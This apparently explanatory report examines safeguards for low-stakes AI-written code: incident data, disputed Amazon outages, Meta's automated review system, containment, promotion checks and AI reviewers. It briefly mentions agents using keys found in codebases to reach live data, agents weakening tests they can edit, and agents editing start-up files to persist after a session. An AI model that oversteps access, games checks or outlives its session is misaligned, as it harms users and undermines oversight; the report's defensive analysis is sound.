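Incident reports describe the low-stakes changes that went wrong, but nobody counts the ones that did no harm. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, advertises a tally of 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. GitHub counted 110 million pull requests opened by coding agents. The rate these figures give, fewer than two cases per million pull requests, means very little because companies don't publish most of their failures, agents can do damage without opening a pull request, and Cyera's cases aren't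 limited to coding.

The scans of public apps come closer to giving a failure rate because they report how many apps the researchers examined. In the broadest scan, the researchers reported no sensitive company data in almost 99% of the 380,000 public pages and apps. Most people who publish an unchecked app will never have a reason to regret it, which is also why the habit of leaving throwaway code unchecked persists. But the scans cover only apps the researchers could find on the public internet, and they look for exposed data rather than wrong results, so they would miss a script that miscounts customers.

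The reports also rarely record how important the author thought the change was. The Nx title check was plainly minor, and Lemkin's app was an experiment, but the founder of Moltbook never called his site disposable. When a report leaves this out, nobody can tell whether the developer skipped a check because the work seemed unimportant, they were in a hurry or they didn't know how to do it.

The companies and researchers who publish these accounts often have something to gain. Wiz, Snyk and Cyera sell security products, so reports of dramatic failures help their business. Companies that make AI tools have reason to blame the user's settings, as Lovable did. A breached company could prefer to blame AI, because an AI mistake may sound like bad luck, or to play down AI's role, because untested AI-written code sounds like negligence.

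The Amazon outages were the most disputed case. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (March 2026) carried a Financial Times report on a briefing note for an internal meeting. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a months-long trend of incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning that a fault in one place affected many others. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) repeated the newspaper's count of four high-severity incidents in one week. One outage kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours.

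Amazon replied that only one of that week's incidents had involved AI tools, which gave advice drawn from the old wiki, and that none had involved AI-written code. It also denied that its cloud service, AWS, was affected or that engineers using AI faced new approval rules. The Financial Times corrected some of its own claims.

The briefing note described a trend over several months, while Amazon's denial about AI-written code concerned the outages of one week. "Gen-AI assisted" could also include an engineer who acted on an AI tool's advice, as Amazon says one did. Amazon has not published a post-mortem with details of what each change was, how important its author thought it was or who had checked it, so outsiders can't determine how much AI contributed.

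The disputed account can remain in public records. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and lists AWS among the affected services. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as its official view. Anyone using the monitor to count failures of AI-written code would still find the Amazon outages there.

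## Which safeguards fit low-stakes changes?

The Nx title check and the shop's sales dashboard did harm, or could have, because nobody thought of them as dangerous. A safeguard for low-stakes changes therefore can't depend on the author's judgment of how risky the change is. There are four approaches, and each affects a different part of the expected-loss calculation.

| Safeguard | Effect in the arithmetic |
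|---|---|
| Review scaled to risk | Spends the cost of checking (c) where a defect would do most harm |
| Containment | Limits the loss (L) that a defect can cause |
| A check at promotion | Makes use of the share of promotions the team notices (n) |
| Automated tests and AI reviewers on every change | Lowers c, usually with a lower or less certain chance of finding a defect (d) |

### Review scaled to risk

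To match review to risk, a team has to sort changes before anyone reads them. The easiest way is to have the author label each change, but the label only describes what the author expects. A program can look up facts about the change instead.

| Signal | What a program can look up | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched | Whether the change edits payment code, access rules or build scripts | The staff page where `and` became `or` |
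| Permissions | What the code may do when it runs | The Nx title check, which could change the project's files |
| Data | Whether the code can reach real customer records | The sales dashboard, once it held real orders |
| Reversibility | Whether restoring the old version undoes the effects | The ten-second script that deletes duplicate customers |

These facts don't change because someone is optimistic or facing a deadline, but they do change when the code is put to a different use. When someone connects the counting script to the discount email, the script's permissions grow, even though it is still labeled "throwaway". The signals can still mislead if the program checks too few places. The Nx workflow got its write access from an old project setting, so a program that read only the new lines could have missed it.

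In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that what a change touches also predicts how much work it will cause reviewers better than what its author writes about it. They trained a model on 33,707 agent-written pull requests, mainly using facts available when each was opened, such as the number of files and lines. They counted a pull request as high-effort if it was among the 20% that drew the most reviews and comments.

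The model ranked a random high-effort pull request above a random ordinary one 96% of the time on later pull requests and 83% on unseen repositories. Guessing would give 50%. On the unseen repositories, a model using only the description scored 52%, and one using only the size of the change scored 65%. If maintainers reviewed only the 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted effort, they would cover 69% of the high-effort ones.

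However, a low-effort pull request can still cause harm. High-effort pull requests were rare among those with fewer than 51 changed lines, so the model would probably rate the one-word fault on the staff page as low effort. Dao and colleagues advise maintainers to flag pull requests with more than 500 added lines, a rule that would also miss that fault.

The size of a change seems to be a poor guide to whether it will fail. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) describes a model for Amazon Prime Video, which had been blocking all changes during live events because it couldn't tell which were risky. Counts of added and deleted lines were unreliable predictors, while measures of the code's structural complexity did much better. The best version of the model caught 83% of risky changes on average across Prime Video's own data and a public dataset. Judging from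 its other reported score, about four in five of the changes it flagged were risky, a share that would fall if risky changes were rarer than in the test data.

Meta has published the most about predicting which changes will cause incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes Meta's diff risk score, a model trained on past changes that caused severe faults for users. The researchers measured how many of those faults Meta would have stopped by holding back the riskiest changes.

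| Share of changes held back | Severe faults caught by a simple statistical model | Severe faults caught by adapted language models |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | About 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | About 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | About 89% |

When the language models scored changes for risk, a change in the riskiest 10% was nearly seven times as likely to cause a severe fault as one in the other 90%. But the other 90% still caused more than half of the severe faults. Such scores are useful for deciding which changes to review first, but they are a much weaker reason to skip reviewing the rest.

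A small team can't train such a model, because training requires a long record of incidents. The online shop could still keep a list of files and permissions that always require a second reader.

### Letting low-risk changes through without a person

Meta now uses its risk score to decide which changes need no human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. Many of the changes it handles come from an agent that follows stored instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. An agent's change must pass several steps.

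1. The stored instructions must have a clean record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents and few changes that people rejected or undid.
2. The change must not touch open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law, or code that requires extra reviews.
3. The risk score must place the change among the safest 20%, or the safest half if the instructions have a strong record.
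4. An AI reviewer must find only safe kinds of edit, such as formatting or added logging, and be at least 8 out of 10 confident.
5. The change then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

Meta also limits how many changes each set of instructions can merge in a day. Code written by people faces a stricter limit by default, and only the safest 5% qualifies to skip human review. Authors can request a human review that RADAR would waive, but calling a change unimportant doesn't help it qualify.

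RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The merged changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Most of that difference could be because RADAR merges safer changes. When even a simple 2024 model ranked Meta's changes by risk, the safer half caused less than a fifth as many severe faults as the riskier half, and RADAR also excludes sensitive code.

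The rates also cover every change RADAR reviewed, including those it rejected. If none of the rejected changes was merged, the incident rate per merged change would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, not 1/50. The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure probably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

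Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. Their results show that a company with extensive tests, gradual releases and quick ways to undo a change can merge hundreds of thousands of low-risk changes this way without an obvious rise in incidents, but not that the AI reviewer finds as many faults as a person would. Meta could test this by sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers instead.

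Meta had also expanded eligibility from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half, and reported no loss of safety. It gave no statistical test for that comparison, and other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

### Keeping throwaway code contained

Containment limits the damage from a mistake even if nobody reads the code. If the shop runs its deletion script on a copy of the customer database, a wrong match destroys only the copy. If the shop gives the counting script only a file of orders with the names removed, and no way to send email, its author doesn't have to guess that a mistake would cost only $100, because the script can't reach anything more valuable.

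Aviation contains software failures and checks software more thoroughly when its failure could do more harm. DO-178C, a standard published by the American organisation RTCA in 2011 and accepted by aviation regulators, gives each piece of aircraft software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet, such as showing that tests cover every requirement.

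| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None for safety | 0 | None |

A safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems determines the level, not the programmers, so a twenty-line function in the flight controls can be Level A while a huge entertainment program is Level E. Software of different levels can share a computer only if the developers show that a fault in one part can't affect another, a separation the standard calls partitioning. Otherwise, all the software takes the level of the most critical part. The software that does the partitioning takes the highest level of anything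 it separates.

A throwaway dashboard that uses the same database password as the shop's payment system deserves as much checking as the payment system. A change to the settings that separate the two systems is high-stakes, even if it is three lines long.

An online shop may change its code many times a day, too often for an aviation-style assessment of each change. Commercial aviation's good safety record is consistent with the approach working, but many other things contribute to that record.

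Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, advises its staff to review each edit by a coding agent for production code, security-sensitive changes, and anything that touches passwords or keys. For scratch work, they can accept edits automatically as long as the agent is confined to one directory. Agents that run unattended for a long time should work only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access and no personal keys. They should get only a short-lived key for the project they are working on.

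These rules fail when people don't set up the isolation. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from the software security non-profit OWASP, many developers run agents that accept their own edits and have the developer's full permissions. An agent on a casual task can then reach anything the developer can. The PocketOS agent apparently gained such access through a key it found in the codebase.

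Isolation can also weaken over time. Dartmouth's guide for development teams, *Securing Agentic Workflows*, warns that long-running sandboxes collect scripts, stored login tokens and other leftovers that would be valuable to an attacker. It recommends deleting the sandbox after each task or wiping it on a schedule. Berkeley Lab warns that on shared computers, an agent can edit a start-up or login file and so keep having an effect after its session ends.

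An expiry date helps with code that people keep using longer than its author expected. Suppose the shop cancels every throwaway script's access to company data after 30 days. Most scripts are out of use by then, so their expiry affects nobody. The weekly count of repeat customers would stop working, and someone would have to ask to renew its access, which would reveal that the script was no longer throwaway. But it would already have run four or five times, and a team that renews everything by habit wouldn't notice the change. Users also need a warning before a script expires, because something important may depend on it.

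No controlled study seems to have measured how many incidents containment prevents, so the case for it rests on how the known incidents happened. Moltbook's visitors and Lemkin's agent could both reach live data they didn't need, and an isolated copy or a stricter access rule would have limited the damage regardless of the quality of the code.

### Noticing a promotion

In the earlier arithmetic, checking code when it was promoted was better than checking everything immediately if the team noticed more than about 40% of promotions. But people often promote code without editing it, so there may be no pull request, and the team has to look for other signs of promotion.

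| What happens | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|
| Someone sets the script to run every week | A new entry in the server's list of timed jobs |
| Someone gives the prototype real customer data | A request for access to the database |
| Strangers can open the app | A new public web address |
| Another program starts to use the output | A new connection or a reference in that program's code |
| A manager starts making decisions from the results | Often none |

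The shop could require someone to read the code and sign off on it before it is scheduled on a company server, given access to live data or given a public address. Containment makes this much easier, because if throwaway code starts with no access to live systems, whoever promotes it has to ask for access. Nobody has to ask if every developer's laptop already holds the keys to the live database.

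In the earlier example, if 5% of throwaway changes are promoted, raising the share of promotions the team notices from 20% to 80% saves about $42 per throwaway change. Isolation that achieves this would be worth setting up if it cost less than $42 per change, even without counting any damage it prevents directly.

The team also needs a record of whether anyone has read the code, because the project's history doesn't show it. A line at the top of the file is enough, such as "generated by an agent, run once, not read". The team also needs a reader who knows the area, who may not be the author, and who has the authority to delay the promotion. That authority is hard to secure, because by the time someone asks for the check, a colleague may already depend on the program and want it live within days, so the check can become a formality.

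Developers may also avoid the check by continuing to run the weekly script from their own laptops with their own access, which creates no new job or request. Slow promotion gives them a reason to do this, so the check should probably take hours, not weeks.

Aviation has an equivalent rule in DO-178C. A manufacturer that wants to use existing software in a more critical role must compare its evidence with the objectives for the new level and fill the gaps. It can't rely on years of trouble-free use in the old role unless it justifies doing so.

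A 2025 scheme from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage information technology, treats prototypes, dashboards and non-production scripts as safe for vibe coding with light human review, but advises against using real customer data in them. Customer-facing pages, business logic and internal administration tools need human review and a trial in a test environment. For financial, healthcare and login systems, ISACA recommends restricting or prohibiting vibe coding. Under this scheme, the shop's dashboard would leave the safest group when the manager asked for last month's real orders, but someone would have to notice that the request involved customer data.

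No published study appears to have measured what share of promotions teams notice or how many faults a check at that point catches. The 40% threshold depends on invented costs. A team can learn its own figure only by tracking what happens to its throwaway code.

### Tests and AI reviewers on every change

Automated tests and AI reviewers don't get tired and cost little per change, so a team can run them on everything. They suit low-stakes changes because nobody has to decide first whether a change matters.

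Tests are most useful when they protect the high-stakes parts of a system from small edits elsewhere. If the shop had a test confirming that an ordinary customer can't open the staff page, the test would have failed when `and` was changed to `or`, however unimportant the ticket looked. Somebody has to think of the test once, and it then runs on every later change. But an agent that can edit the tests may also weaken them. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR won't automatically merge changes made from stored agent instructions whose names include words such as "test", so that a person sees changes to the testing systems.

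AI reviewers can find faults that no existing test covers, but it is unclear how many they miss. In the benchmarks described earlier, the best reviewer caught 53% of wrong patches in one study and identified 72% of known bugs in another. Studies of their use in real projects mostly count comments and merges rather than missed faults.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik et al., 2026) compared agent-written pull requests that received review comments only from automated reviewers with those that received them only from people.

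| | Only automated reviewers | Only people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 281 | 1,176 |
| Merged | 45.2% | 68.4% |
| Closed without merging | 34.9% | 21.6% |
| Still open | 19.9% | 10.0% |

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that automated reviewers do worse work. Maintainers are more likely to comment on changes they want, so unwanted pull requests may get only automated comments. An AI reviewer that correctly pointed out serious faults would also lower the merge rate.

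The researchers then examined the 98 pull requests in the first column that closed without merging. Using keywords and manual checks, they counted a comment as useful if it raised a matter such as a crash, a security flaw or a design problem. In 60.2% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were useful. The average share of useful comments was below 60% for 12 of the 13 review tools.

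Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that poor comments from review tools, which included conventional security scanners as well as AI reviewers, contribute to abandoned pull requests. But they did not score the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as poor. Their finding is better evidence that developers have to read many unhelpful comments, so automatic review still takes up their time. They recommend using the tools for narrow checks, such as security flaws, and still requiring a person's approval.

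How an AI's review is presented may affect the judgement of a person who reads it before deciding. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested this with 34 people who knew Python, recruited online in May 2025. Each person decided whether to accept nine real changes with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For three changes, they saw only the AI's recommendation to accept or reject. For another three, they also saw its reasons, and for the other three, they saw its reasons and detailed explanations attached to particular lines of code.

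| What participants saw | Average trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 |
| Recommendation, reasons and explanations in the code | 3.99 |

Only the difference between the lowest and highest trust scores was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants agreed with the AI most often, in 89.2% of decisions, when they saw the reasons without the detailed explanations. The researchers suggest that the fuller explanations prompted people to question the AI more. The time people took did not differ significantly.

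Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because participants who accepted a wrong recommendation also counted as agreeing. The changes were short pieces of practice code, many participants weren't professional developers, and a mistake in the random assignment made some sets of changes appear more often in some conditions than in others. GPT-4o is also much weaker than current models. The experiment still shows that trust and agreement don't always change together, so a team shouldn't judge an AI reviewer by how much developers say they trust it.

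People may read a change less carefully after seeing that an AI has approved it. Suppose the AI catches 53% of defects and a person working alone catches 60%. If their misses are independent, the person's rate can fall to about 15% before the two together catch fewer defects than the person did alone. If they tend to miss the same defects, the person's rate can't fall nearly as far. AI review is fast enough to require easily on every change, but its speed doesn't show how much human reading it can replace.

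### Should a person review everything?

The argument for reviewing every change is that nobody can reliably identify the dangerous ones in advance. The Nx title check looked like routine maintenance, and Meta's risk score would have ranked many changes that later caused severe faults among the safer ones. A rule without exceptions also prevents arguments about what to review when a deadline is close. Review spreads knowledge of the code too, as Adams and colleagues note, so a team that stops reading small changes may gradually understand its own system less.

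The argument against having people review low-stakes changes is that they don't have the time. At Meta, significant lines in each change that people merged rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer rose by 51%, which together roughly tripled the code per developer. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

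People may stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Dartmouth warns that requiring manual approval for everything leads developers to click through, and Anthropic's testers were similarly less likely to refuse a dangerous command after dozens of prompts.

For example, suppose the shop's team makes 100 changes in a week and has $1,000 worth of reviewing time. A defect would cost $50,000 in any of ten of these changes and $100 in any of the other 90. Each change has a 5% chance of having a defect. As before, $50 of reading finds 60% of defects and each further $50 finds 60% of those left, so $10 of reading finds about 17%.

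| How the team spends the $1,000 | Expected loss left |
|---|---|
| $10 on every change | About $21,200 |
| $50 on each of 20 changes, including 2 of the high-stakes ones | About $22,400 |
| $50 on each of 20 changes, including 3 of the high-stakes ones | About $20,900 |
| $50 on each of 20 changes, including 8 of the high-stakes ones | About $13,400 |
| $100 on each of the 10 high-stakes changes | $4,450 |

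If the team picked 20 changes at random, it would expect to include two of the high-stakes ones and would do slightly worse than if it skimmed everything. If it included three, it would do better than skimming. A sorting rule therefore doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth using when time is short, although a poor one gains little. Sorting would matter much less if the team had time to read everything properly.

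An AI reviewer can cover all 100 changes for about $9 in model fees, at the price measured earlier. If it caught half of the defects, and missed different ones from the human reviewers, it would halve every figure in the table. Developers would still have to look into its false alarms. AI can therefore review every change while people concentrate on those that could do the most damage, which is close to what Meta does. But if the sorting rule overlooks a dangerous change, that change may not get a human reviewer.

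### Official guidance and company rules

Security agencies have begun to publish advice on AI-written code, mostly about limits on what the tools can do. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on adopting AI agents carefully, with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The risks include AI agents gaining more access than intended and leaving it unclear who is accountable. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026), published in October, is for everyone who uses or oversees vibe coding in an organisation, including people responsible for compliance and data security.

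Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in March 2026 that vibe coding was a chance to replace manually written software that is often insecure, but called for tools designed from the start not to introduce vulnerabilities. Dave Chismon, one of the centre's technology chiefs, argued that AI-generated code was for now an intolerable risk for many organisations. Because his judgement is about organisations, it offers little guidance on a script on one developer's laptop.

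The agencies give no evidence that following this advice reduces incidents. It is best read as their judgement about known risks, and much of it is consistent with older security practice.

Companies' own rules are more specific. Amazon's are the best known, but the company disputes reports about them. After the outages of early 2026, Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, repeated a Financial Times report that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The report cited an email from Dave Treadwell, Amazon's senior vice president for retail technology. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false.

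NDTV, citing documents reported by Business Insider, describes a different rule. It says Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Engineers must get two people to review their work and use an internal tool to document and approve changes. Roytburg, citing CNBC's reporting of the documents, writes that Treadwell acknowledged the company hadn't fully established safeguards for generative AI.

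Both accounts could be accurate, because a temporary rule for every change to the most important systems is different from a rule about engineers who use AI. Amazon may also have considered the sign-off rule and dropped it.

The reported system-based rule fits the evidence better than the sign-off rule. Software can check whether a change affects one of the 335 listed systems, while the sign-off rule depends on engineers saying when they used AI. In a company where most engineers use AI, the sign-off rule would also soon apply to nearly every change. The author's seniority is also a doubtful guide to how much harm a change could do. Under the sign-off rule, a junior engineer would need senior approval for an AI-written test data script, but a senior engineer could edit the checkout page without it.

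But even a rule that targets the right changes has to be hard to skip. According to NDTV, Amazon's documents attribute the 5 March outage, and 6.3 million lost orders, to a production change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. If the deployment software had blocked the change until it was approved, the engineer could not have skipped that step.
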